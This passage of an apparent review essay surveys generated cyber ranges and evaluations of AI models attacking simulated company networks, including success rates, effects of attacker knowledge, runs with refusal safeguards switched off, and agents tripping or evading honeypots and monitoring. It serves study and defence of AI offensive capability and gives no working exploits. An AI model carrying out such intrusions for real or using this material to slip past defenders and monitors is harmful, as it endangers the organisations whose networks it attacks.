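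Jiang and colleagues therefore audited a random sample of 150 accepted ranges. In 146 of them (97.3%), the flaw still had its original effect. In 142 (94.7%), the record correctly described the access the attack required and the access it gained. Given the sample size, the true rates are probably above 93% and 89%. That seems good enough for practice exercises, but the mislabelled ranges would matter more to a researcher studying which kinds of flaw a particular model can't handle.

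A range can pass both the recorded attack and the audit and still contain a shortcut. If Brackwater's firewall mistakenly let the web server contact the database, an agent following the intended route would still reach every objective in order, so the range would pass. Jiang and colleagues note that a successful attack doesn't prove that no other attack path exists. Testing forbidden connections as well as permitted ones, as ScenarioForge does, would help, but it can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to forbid.

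RangeFactory also rejects some usable ranges. Its attack agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers gave 150 of the rejected candidates to Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four models they later tested in the ranges, it completed 12. At the same rate, about 55 of all 692 rejected candidates would be usable.

Losing 55 ranges out of more than a thousand matters little for training people, but the loss is probably not random. The attacks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro couldn't complete, even with a recorded procedure for each step, are likely to include the hardest ones, which evaluators need to tell strong models apart. Jiang and colleagues say they don't assume the accepted set is unbiased, and that a rejected candidate should not be counted as an impossible one.

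The published ranges are also narrow in scope. Each has a straight chain of three compromises, runs in Linux containers and relies on publicly listed flaws. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to cover Windows networks with central account management, the permission systems of cloud services, or attacks that branch. These limits exclude a good deal of ordinary office computing. They also exclude the original Brackwater, where the red team enters the office computer with a forgotten password, because RangeFactory puts a publicly listed flaw in every layer and a forgotten password isn't one.

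### Designing the solution first

Skandylas and Asplund's generator arranges the network and the attacker's route so that, according to its rules, a solution must exist. It uses no language model and runs no exploits during generation.

The user specifies the general shape of the network, the groups of machines it should contain and any constraints between them. A constraint might require both Brackwater's office and its web server to be present, with traffic allowed between them. A program called Alloy then finds arrangements that satisfy the constraints. The VSDL system of Costa and colleagues used a solver to check one intended scenario, whereas Skandylas and Asplund want as many different scenarios as the constraints allow.

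The generator then builds the storyline with a method borrowed from video games. It puts locks between parts of the network and hides a key for each. A lock might be a firewall rule or a login, and a key might be a password. To place the keys, the generator first removes the locked connections, which splits the network into separate pieces. It picks one piece as the start and puts a key in it. Then it adds the part of the network behind the matching lock and places the next key anywhere in the enlarged area.

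At Brackwater, the red team might start at the web server, with a lock between it and the office. The software must put the office password on the web server's side of the lock, because it has not yet added the office when it places the password. This prevents the kind of circular dependency that ScenarioForge has to check for. Within each group of machines, the software works out everything an attacker could gain and chooses objectives only from that list.

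In their simulator, this guarantees that every scenario has a solution. On virtual machines, Skandylas and Asplund say, the guarantee holds only if every flaw has a working exploit and no exploit knocks out a machine or connection that the attacker needs later. Those are large assumptions, given that RangeFactory's records were based on real attacks and matching by capability alone still produced a completed attack only 43.5% of the time. Skandylas and Asplund may do better because they use a small set of older programs that people can prepare carefully. But their evaluation measures the generator's speed and the variety of its output, and includes no attacks on the virtual machines.

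The generator produced 25 networks in 46 seconds and 125 in just under 17 minutes, so the average time per network rose from about two seconds to eight. Starting and configuring the virtual machines would take additional time. A specification with five groups of machines allows 15,552 different networks, and one with twelve allows about 11.5 million.

The number of networks can overstate their variety, because they are all built from three types of group with six vulnerabilities in each type. Millions of layouts might help a program learn to navigate unfamiliar networks, but a student who has learned to exploit the same 18 flaws would probably get bored much sooner. RangeFactory has only 287 chains, but they use 213 different vulnerable programs.

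Skandylas and Asplund measure difficulty by the number of tasks the attacker must complete, and they show that larger networks with more locks and objectives require more tasks. An instructor can use this to make an exercise longer, but it is less clear whether the exercise also becomes harder, since ten routine logins may be easier than exploiting one obscure flaw.

Experts have to supply most of the facts in this system. For every type of group, they list the machines, the software that could run on them and the flaws in that software. They also state what each flaw requires and what it grants, whereas RangeFactory learns this by attacking. Each entry takes only a line or so, which Skandylas and Asplund cite as evidence that the system is easy to extend, though they acknowledge that outsiders would need to test the claim. For virtual machines, someone must also write a script to install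 and configure each program, flaw and key. The simulator needs estimates of how often each action succeeds and what it costs.

An expert's mistake in one of these lines affects every network that uses it. If the line overstates the access that Brackwater's web server flaw gives, the generator will produce thousands of scenarios that are logically valid but impossible to finish. Testing an attack on that flaw alone would reveal the mistake. The two approaches would probably work well together. The locks and keys would supply the passwords and more varied routes that RangeFactory lacks, and running a complete attack would test what Skandylas and Asplund have to assume.

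### Finding a path in an existing network

Both systems design the network and the attack together. AEGIS, by Tung and colleagues, instead looks for an attack path through an exercise network that an organisation already has, which may be a copy of its real one.

Tung and colleagues first tried two existing attack agents on the office part of the CIDeX network, running each three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. Both agents found machines and possible flaws, but neither moved from one compromised machine to another. They tended to dismiss an exploit because of a version number without trying it, or to keep working on something unpromising. The researchers concluded that they should use an advantage that real attackers don't have, which is that the organisers of an exercise own the network and can look inside every machine.

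AEGIS uses this access to list the software on each machine and search for published exploits. It then tries each exploit separately, from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a firewall between the parts can't affect the result. An exploit counts as successful only if the agent creates a file on the target, and AEGIS checks for the file directly. The exploits that work become the possible steps in a path.

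In the last stage, AEGIS tries to link the steps by carrying them out from outside the network. Each attempt takes 10 to 20 minutes, so it can't try everything. It uses a search method that favours promising steps but still tries some others, and it goes back to an earlier point when a step fails. Like RangeFactory, AEGIS tests exploits alone and then in sequence, but its result applies to the actual network used in the exercise.

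AEGIS can guarantee only that any path it finds has worked. It may find none, because it depends largely on software with known flaws and published exploits. Its paths were also simpler than those of human experts, compromising three or four machines, while two human-written scenarios in the same exercise compromised 11 and 28. AEGIS did not plan ways for the attacker to keep access over time or to spread to many machines at once.

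Tung and colleagues say that AEGIS shortens the work from months to days, but they still expect experts to choose among the paths, make the attacker's behaviour believable and add missing techniques. This division of labour seems sensible, because showing that an exploit works doesn't determine what defenders should learn. The search also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers of CIDeX had not intended. They learned of these before the exercise began, when such shortcuts are still easy to close.

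## What an attack in a range shows about real networks

An attack path that AEGIS finds works in the exercise network where AEGIS tested it. Brackwater's owner would ask the harder question of whether an attack that succeeds against a copy of the company would also succeed against the company itself. The answer depends on what the copy reproduces, and people who call a range realistic may mean any of three things.

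People who call a range realistic may mean that its software behaves as it does in real use, with the same flaws. They may mean that its network resembles a real organisation's, with a mixture of machines, restrictions and forgotten passwords. Or they may mean that defenders respond, so that a careless intruder loses access. A range can be realistic in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, a copy of Brackwater could run the genuine web program, including its flaw, but have only three machines in a row and nobody monitoring them.

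### Software, networks and defenders

Published ranges resemble real networks most closely in their software. The programs in RangeFactory and their flaws are real. AgentCyberRange, by Liu and colleagues, has eight ranges and a separate set of tests on 15 real web applications, which contain 110 flaws in total. Some of these flaws were public, some were undisclosed, and the researchers added others. The agents they tested also found flaws that were not on the list, including previously unknown ones in popular software. Such a discovery applies outside the range at once, because other people have installed the same program. The main exception is a company whose settings block the attack.

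Networks are harder to imitate. Mahmoud Ghanem designs ranges for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced AI models. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that most capture-the-flag contests run only Linux, let every machine reach every other, and contain few false leads. Company networks also run Windows, and intruders spend much of their time searching machines that lead nowhere. Contest organisers leave out these dead ends because they bore players. The institute chose virtual machines over containers for its ranges so that it could run other operating systems and control the network in detail.

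By this standard, RangeFactory's three-step chains of Linux containers are only partly realistic. Ghanem also thinks that programs that build ranges from a stock of parts tend to lose the links between those parts, such as a document in one part of the network that reveals the layout of another. Brackwater's forgotten password depends on such a link. A generator can easily put a password on the web server, but adding the old email that explains whose it is takes more planning.

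Defenders who respond are the rarest of the three. Ghanem would first check whether an agent can avoid setting off a monitoring system, but finds that contests hardly ever model good monitoring. The institute's best-known ranges have had the same gap.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four zones. The attacker begins with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

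In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

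The network was an easy target because its designers had built in a route through it, and it had no active defenders and few defensive tools. A model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It promised ranges with stronger security, active monitoring and real-time incident response.

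### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range so far, has stronger security. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers worked through the likely threats and intentionally planted no route for an attacker. Unlike RangeFactory's ranges, Zero Energy came with no guarantee that an attack was possible.

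The institute ran three OpenAI models against it. Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attack would cost than the $50 figure used in headlines.

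The models also worked in ways the AI Security Institute had not seen in its ranges before, forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody intentionally placed there, and calls this a rapid advance since April.

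Three conditions limit that conclusion. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse or block cyberattacks, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network during the test. And according to the news site Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start by providing internal access that the designers had not intended.

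The error weakens any claim about how the model would get into such a network from outside, but it matters less for claims about what the model did once inside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the extra access was not enough to win. The error also made the range more like a real company's network in one respect, because firms that follow good practice still misconfigure things. This error occurred despite five months of preparation and an outside review of the design.

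In other respects, Zero Energy was probably tidier than most companies' networks. A five-month-old range has no accounts belonging to people who left years ago, and no server that everyone is afraid to switch off. Brackwater's web server still holds a password that someone put there and forgot. Many real networks might therefore be easier to attack than Zero Energy, at least until somebody notices.

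### What the attacker knows at the start

Zero Energy is a single network, so it can't show how success changes with the attacker's knowledge, the length of the chain or the size of the network. Jiang and colleagues could vary all three because they had 1,148 ranges from RangeFactory, a collection they called RangeBench. They tested four models on it, allowing each model one attempt per range, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns, and no instructions for carrying out the exploits.

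The researchers gave the models three levels of information. At Brackwater, a model at the lowest level would have the web server's address and the objective of reading one customer's record. The second level would add a map of the network. The highest would also add the services on the target machines, the CVE numbers of their flaws and any login details the attack requires. The table shows how often each model completed the whole chain.

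| Model | Address and objective | With a network map | With services, flaws and logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map helped little, while the list of targets and flaws at least doubled every model's success. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out which programs an attacker can exploit, and how. However, the flaws were public, so a model may have recognised some of the CVE numbers from its training. And because the models received the services, flaws and logins together, the test can't show which helped most.

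An outsider attacking a company usually starts with about as much knowledge as the models in the first column, so 15.4% may be the more realistic figure for Kimi-K3. It could still be too low for a patient attacker, who can take longer than an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success against Zero Energy took more than five hours. The 15.4% could also be too high for a well-maintained network, because every RangeBench network contains a working chain of known flaws, and many companies will have installed the updates that fix such flaws.

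Liu and colleagues also varied how much information the system received and found a similar pattern. Their best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the eight networks when it had only an entry address, and 46.3% when it also had the layout, the specific flaws and some hints. On the web applications, hints raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0%. These percentages count individual tasks, whereas RangeBench counts whole attacks, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. Even so, GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones but failed about two thirds of the network tasks when it had only an entry address, so a model's success in one network is a poor guide to its success in another.

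### Longer chains and larger networks

In RangeBench, between a quarter and nearly half of the runs that compromised the first machine did not go on to compromise the third, depending on the model. With full information, Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate fell from 44.3% at the first machine to 23.5% at the third.

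At each step after the first, Kimi-K3 succeeded about 87% of the time. If that rate held, it would complete a chain of 11 machines, the length of the shorter human-written scenario at CIDeX, in about 18% of runs. This is only an illustration, because the runs that reached the third machine probably had easier flaws than average, and an hour might not be enough for 11 compromises. Jiang and colleagues also can't tell whether the decline came from later exploits being harder or from the agent losing track of what it was doing. They say a test would have to start agents from a standard foothold to distinguish the two.

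Larger networks mostly slowed the agents down. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, success fell by about ten percentage points for every model, while the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. The one-hour time limit may account for part of the fall in success. In the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although these figures include some waiting that did not count towards the limit. An attacker with more time might succeed almost as often in a large network as in a small one.

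These results are less precise than a sample of 1,148 ranges would give, because the sample size is the number of distinct chains, 287. The researchers use Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious formula that works for any distribution of results. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is √(ln(2/0.05) ÷ (2 × 287)) = 0.080, or eight percentage points. Kimi-K3 scored 55.7%, so its true rate could be between 47.7% and 63.7%. The margin for a difference between two conditions is 16 points.

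Full information improved results over an address alone by 19 to 40 points, which exceeds that margin for all four models. The effect of network size is within the margin, as is the gap between each model and the next one in the table. The size effect is probably still real, because every model's success fell with each increase in size. But all the models attacked the same chains, so their results are not four independent confirmations. Because the study used one attempt per range, it also can't measure how often a model that failed would have succeeded on a second try.

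Jiang and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure, so GPT-5.6-Luna may rank low partly because it declined to attack. It also stopped sooner, after a median of 27 minutes per run, compared with about 45 or more for the others. RangeBench has no results for either of the models that solved Zero Energy.

### When someone is watching

Some of AgentCyberRange's networks have honeypots as well as antivirus software and a simulated defender. Honeypots are decoy machines that no employee has reason to use, so any contact with one is a sign of an intruder. Liu and colleagues found that agents triggered the honeypots and left other warning signs, and that agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past a machine's defences. The researchers concluded in June that current systems were not yet reliable attackers from start to finish. Zero Energy has since made that conclusion out of date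 for undefended networks, but it has no bearing on honeypots.

Newer models may not be much better at evading detection than older ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. It improved more on simulated network attacks, from 94% to 100%, and on finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in various targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones.

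Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so the range showed a very large improvement in attacking ability. Irregular's figures suggest that little of this improvement was in avoiding detection, so a monitored version of Zero Energy might have shown a much smaller one. That is a guess, because short evasion tasks differ from hiding in a company network for 40 hours, and Irregular's comparison does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

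The lack of defenders in a range matters more for some companies than for others. A bank may have staff who read alerts all night and can disconnect a machine within minutes. Brackwater, a floor tile manufacturer, may have no monitoring software, and if it does, the alerts probably go to someone who reads them in the morning. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would end at about half past nine on Saturday. A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a company like this.

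### From the copy to the company

Suppose a model breaks into the copy of Brackwater in three of ten attempts. The owner can conclude from even one of those successes that the model can carry out every step in order without human help. The AI Security Institute drew a similar conclusion from The Last Ones, judging that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them.

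The owner can't conclude that an attack on the real company would succeed 30% of the time. The copy may be easier or harder to attack than the original. Each attempt in the range also starts with clean machines, whereas after a failed attack on the company, somebody may have noticed and changed the passwords. An attacker who wanted Brackwater might get only one or two good tries, but one who would settle for any company could try ten, and three successes would be an excellent result.

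Averages over many ranges have a similar problem. RangeBench's ranges are a sample of what RangeFactory can build and were not chosen to represent real companies. They are much better for comparisons, such as measuring the effect of telling the agent which flaws to use, than for forecasting how many companies an agent could break into.

A model's failure in a range is weaker evidence about real networks than a success. Mythos Preview at first could not finish Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It had become stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure did not show that it was weak at attacking industrial systems. A later version finished in three of ten attempts. In both ranges, the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving with larger budgets up to that limit. *How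 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute's July comparison, notes that the record of a failed run doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not keep a long plan going.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC, says that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world performance. The two bodies have responded by trying the models in the government's own cyber defence, on a real network. This tests a model's value to defenders, but measuring its value to attackers equally well would require attacking a live network with its owner's permission, which few owners would want to give.

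### How long a range stays informative

A fixed range can rank models by success rate only while some of them fail. When Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. Zero Energy reached that point the first time the institute used it. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Sol solved nothing and both Astra models solved everything, so success rates show a leap between generations but can't distinguish the two Astra models, which can still be compared by time and cost.

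When models score near the maximum on a test, replacing its flaws can make it useful again. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The original score may have depended partly on familiarity with older flaws, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, a high score on an old test is weak evidence that a model can exploit a flaw made public last week.

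Automatic generation has a clear advantage here, because RangeFactory could add new flaws to its library and produce new chains in days, while the institute needed five months for one network. But RangeFactory discards the attacks that its own agent can't complete, so new flaws alone would not make its networks hard enough for the strongest models. Those models probably need features that take more work to build, such as a network with no planted route and defenders who respond.

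The Last Ones can no longer separate the strongest models, but the range can still help to show when an ability that first appeared in a closely controlled model has reached one that anybody can download. In July, the AI Security Institute ran it with two open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about seven months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse. The institute treats range results as weaker evidence than results from its larger set of short tasks, because it has only a few ranges. In August, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed a simulated network attack (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

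## Whether generated ranges make better defenders

The results from Zero Energy and RangeBench are about attackers, but most people who build generated ranges justify them by their value to defenders. They argue that generation makes exercises cheaper, that defenders then get more exercises and more varied ones, that varied practice makes them more skilled, and that this skill carries over to real incidents.

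Generated ranges make defenders safer only if lower costs lead to more practice, the practice builds skill, and the skill carries over to real incidents. For example, Brackwater's only IT technician might go from no exercises to a new one every month and learn to win them. If the technician would still overlook an intruder on the company's real network, Brackwater is no safer. The evidence is strong that generated ranges cost less, weaker that they improve skill, and very thin that they help in real incidents.

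### Cheaper exercises

AEGIS reduced the preparation of attack paths from months to days, and ScenarioForge can deploy a finished plan in minutes. These tools save time on the scenario, but not for the people who take part in the exercise. Tung and colleagues report that 129 people took part in the AEGIS scenarios at CIDeX, a three-day exercise. If they all attended throughout, that is 387 person-days, or about 18 person-months, compared with up to 30 person-months to prepare the two human-written attack paths. An exercise on this scale would still take a lot of staff time even if the scenario took none to prepare.

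Small employers probably have more to gain. Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026), in *T1GER*, worked with a commercial security operations centre, a team that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks. The centre has 10 to 15 staff, including interns who often stay for one semester. Junior analysts in this industry typically leave within a year, so the centres are always training replacements. They can't simply share training material, because each centre has its own tools and procedures. A team of this size might spend a few days on a scenario but could never spend 30 person-months.

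### More variety

Skandylas and Asplund expect automated generation to make scenarios more varied and to reduce effort and human error. *Evaluating ASCERT* offers some support. In that study, researchers gave the ASCERT prototype source material on the Colonial Pipeline, Equifax and SolarWinds attacks and examined how well it reproduced them. The scenarios were varied and suited their context, and users could choose a response and see the consequences immediately. But the prototype did not reliably produce the same exercise from the same inputs.

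The evaluation treats this inconsistency as partly a strength, because real attacks are unpredictable too. That is reasonable for practice, but it makes progress harder to measure. If Brackwater's technician does better in June than in January, the June exercise may just have been easier. An instructor can avoid this problem by saving a generated scenario and reusing it, at least until trainees start sharing the answers.

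*Evaluating ASCERT* rated the scenarios but did not measure whether trainees learned anything. The work on *AiCEF* (2022), an earlier system that used machine learning to assemble exercises from unstructured text, had a group of experts review the output but did not measure learning either. Experts can judge whether a scenario resembles a real attack, but their approval is weak evidence that anyone would learn from it.

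Brackwater would probably benefit most from new exercises that resemble its own organisation. *Attack Trace Dataset Generation Considering Organizational System Characteristics*, by Kumazaki, Kotani and Okabe, describes a tool that tailors attack data to one organisation. It copies the organisation's settings onto virtual machines, picks attacks that suit those machines, and records the logs and changed files that each attack leaves behind. The researchers hope that staff with little security training could then trace visible damage back to the attack that caused it.

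The test covered only two attacks on one Windows computer, and both ran automatically. The tool recovered the file that one attack had created but missed the files from the other. All the logs it collected were empty, apparently because the computer had not recorded the activity. A blue team in that range would have had very little to investigate. RangeFactory would not catch this fault, because it accepts a range when the attack succeeds, whether or not the attack leaves any evidence. A range for defenders also needs a check that the attack leaves enough evidence for someone to work out what happened.

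### What people learn from an exercise

Studies that measured learning have mostly used hand-designed exercises. These studies can show whether defenders learn from range practice, but not whether generated ranges teach them as effectively.

Glas, Messmann and Pernul (2024), in *Complex yet attainable?*, tested 89 students who had little practical security experience. The students spent about an hour detecting and responding to attacks on an industrial network. Immediately before and after, they answered three multiple-choice questions on each of five topics. Average scores rose on every topic, by 18 to 33 percentage points. The average for knowledge of attacks, for example, rose from 59% to 82%.

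That is a large gain for an hour's work, but the study had no control group. Students who spent the same hour reading a good handout might have improved as much. The researchers also excluded students who did not finish the exercise or the questionnaires, and those students may well have learned less. The second test came straight after the exercise, so it did not measure how much students would remember a month later.

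The T1GER study did have a control group. Glas and colleagues randomly assigned 144 students from two universities to two versions of the exercise that the security operations centre already used for new analysts. Both versions had the same technical range and attack, but the new one added automatic feedback on each task, more guidance and a leaderboard. Students who used the new version found it more motivating and less mentally demanding, finished faster, and were more likely to finish in the time allowed. However, the two groups' knowledge results were equivalent.

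*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, points out that this trial compared the redesigned exercise with the old one, so it doesn't measure the benefit of training over no training. The trial is still useful for deciding what to automate. The researchers saved trainees' time by improving the instructions and feedback, without changing the network. A generator that produces many networks but no teaching material would leave out the improvements that saved time in this trial.

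Who the trainees are also matters. *EduSOC* (2026) tested a simulated security operations centre with AI incident responders on 50 students, and their average knowledge score rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10. Most of the gain came from the 19 postgraduates in information security, who improved by 1.95 points. The 11 management students improved by only 0.09, and the remaining 20, who studied IT and management, improved by about 0.3, judging by the published averages. People may need some background to benefit, but the security postgraduates also had more room to improve, because they started with a lower average than the management students (6.00 compared with 7.18).

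*Building Task Teams for Incident Response* (Balkan, 2025) found that a brief training intervention did not significantly improve incident-response teams' shared mental models, meaning their common understanding of the task and of one another's roles. Brackwater's technician works alone, but a larger company's response to an attack depends on this shared understanding, which multiple-choice questions about tools don't measure.

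None of these studies tested whether varied practice is better than repeating one exercise, although this is the main educational argument for generating ranges. In a simple experiment, half of a class would defend ten different networks, the other half would defend the same network ten times, and then everyone would defend an eleventh that nobody had seen. Until recently, preparing the eleven networks would have been the main expense, but language models can now generate them.

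### How blue teams rated generated attacks

The most direct comparison of generated and human-written scenarios comes from CIDeX. Six blue teams each faced two human-written scenarios and one from AEGIS over the three days. The next day, participants rated each scenario on how much they felt they had learned, how engaging and believable it was, and how much it challenged them, without knowing which one AEGIS had generated.

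Tung and colleagues had usable answers from 75 of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario. On all four measures, generated and human-written scenarios differed on average by less than 0.05 standard deviations, well within the limit of 0.5 that the researchers had set for calling them equivalent.

This is good evidence that participants found the generated attacks as worthwhile as the others, but it doesn't show that they learned as much, because nobody tested their skills. People can rate an exercise more highly without learning more from it. In the 2024 study of 89 students, Glas and colleagues found that those who rated the exercise as more engaging did better on its practical tasks but did not gain more knowledge.

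The equal ratings are also surprising, because the scenarios were so different:

| | AEGIS, scenario A | AEGIS, scenario B | Human, spying group | Human, criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines compromised | 3 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Exploits of publicly listed flaws | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other attack techniques | 4 | 5 | 14 | 10 |

Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. That could be right, since a team can only investigate so much in a day. But participants can't easily rate the value of something that was missing. None of the AEGIS scenarios included ways for the attacker to keep access after being discovered, while both human scenarios did. If Brackwater's technician had practised only on attacks like those in the AEGIS scenarios, they might respond to a real break-in by changing every password and declaring the incident over, but miss a hidden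 program that lets the intruder back in the following week.

The generated side of the comparison also had some human help. The researchers selected three of the paths AEGIS produced, and a person had to give AEGIS some guidance before its attacks could evade detection. The result therefore supports generation with an expert in charge, as Tung and colleagues recommend.

### From the exercise to the job

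There is very little evidence on whether people who train in ranges handle real incidents better. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* says the field has a persistent weakness in that researchers evaluate training away from the job it is meant to change. But it describes one programme for shipping staff that adjusted its difficulty to each trainee and was evaluated on retention and incident response as well as knowledge. Glas and colleagues say their 2024 study can't determine the long-term effect of training, which they want to examine inside organisations next.

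Real incidents are a poor test because they are rare and no two are alike. A better test would be to give extra exercises to randomly chosen analysts. Some months later, testers would harmlessly attack the live network, with the owner's permission, and record how quickly each analyst noticed. The centre in the T1GER study has only four permanent employees who regularly investigate alerts, so several employers would have to take part. This would be expensive, but a large security company could afford it.

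Companies that sell ranges have plenty of data, but most of it comes from inside the ranges. CMD+CTRL Security analysed more than 1,100 of its own events from January 2019 to June 2025, in which tens of thousands of people completed over 600,000 challenges. It reports that repeat players raised their scores by 126% and completed 98% more challenges, and presents this as a sign that training strengthens an organisation's resilience.

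The figures don't show that generated ranges make better defenders. People who come back are probably more motivated than those who don't, and they have learned how the platform works. If players earn points for each challenge they complete, most of the higher score comes from completing more challenges. A score 2.26 times as high from 1.98 times as many challenges is only about 14% more per challenge. Some of that may be real skill, but a customer who wants to know whether staff will stop an attack needs a different measurement.

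On its product page, SimSpace says its *Artificial Range Intelligence Agent* lets teams generate and modify ranges in minutes instead of days. This is plausible given what the published systems can do, but the claim is only about build time, and a range built quickly can still teach defenders nothing.

### Training software to defend a network

Software defenders are easier to study than people. An experimenter can run the same agent through the same attack a hundred times, wipe its memory between runs and compare it with a copy that is identical except for its training.

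*Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 design for an automated blue team. At Brackwater, it would collect network traffic, logs and staff requests for help in one database. AI models would search this material for signs of an attack. Separate software would then choose and carry out a response, such as changing a firewall rule, restarting a machine or replying to an employee. Language models mainly improve the analysis, but they can also write the commands and reports.

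One way to train the decision-making part is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program might defend a simulated Brackwater thousands of times, gaining points when it stops the intruder and losing them when it interrupts customers' orders. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) says that this works in simulation but requires somebody to model the network by hand, which limits its practical use. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) says that the resulting strategies cover only a narrow set of attacks and responses. Automatic generation could help with both problems by supplying many networks and attacks.

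A language model needs less of this training because it already has general knowledge of security. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) further trained a small model on incident response. Their system also looks up relevant information during an incident and compares the likely results of several actions before choosing one. It planned recoveries up to 22% faster than leading general-purpose models, and it matched a reinforcement-learning method without any training on the particular incident. The comparison used the previous generation of leading models, so the 22% may no longer hold. The more lasting result is that a useful defender can be small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so a company like Brackwater could use one without sending its logs to anyone.

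The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* guesses what the intruder is doing, predicts what alerts that should cause, and compares the prediction with the alerts that arrive. If its guess is that the intruder controls only Brackwater's web server, it should predict no suspicious logins in the office. If one appears, it has to revise the guess.

A range is a good place to test such an agent. The operator starts a clean copy of Brackwater with simulated customers placing orders, launches an attack without warning, and gives the agent access to the logs and the firewall. The operator then records how soon the agent noticed the attack, how far the attack got, and whether customers could still buy tiles. Without that last measurement, an agent could get the best score by taking the web server offline at the start. The Locked Shields exercise also scores its human blue teams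 on keeping services available, as well as on resisting attacks and reporting incidents.

### The Locked Shields recordings

Locked Shields is also a source of training data. Each of its human blue teams defends more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including industrial control systems and 5G equipment. Dijk and colleagues recorded the partners' run that preceded the 2024 exercise and published it as the LSPR24 dataset. They started with more than 6 million log entries and over 400 GB of recorded traffic, and the dataset contains 20 million flows (records of one machine communicating with another) over 31.6 hours. Labels identify the red team's traffic, including attacks that pass through one compromised machine to reach the next, which were classified less accurately in the previous year's dataset.

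Much of the data's value is in the ordinary traffic. Suricata, a widely used program for detecting intrusions, raised many alarms when there was no malicious activity. A developer can use the recordings to test whether a new detector does better, and others can repeat the test on the same data.

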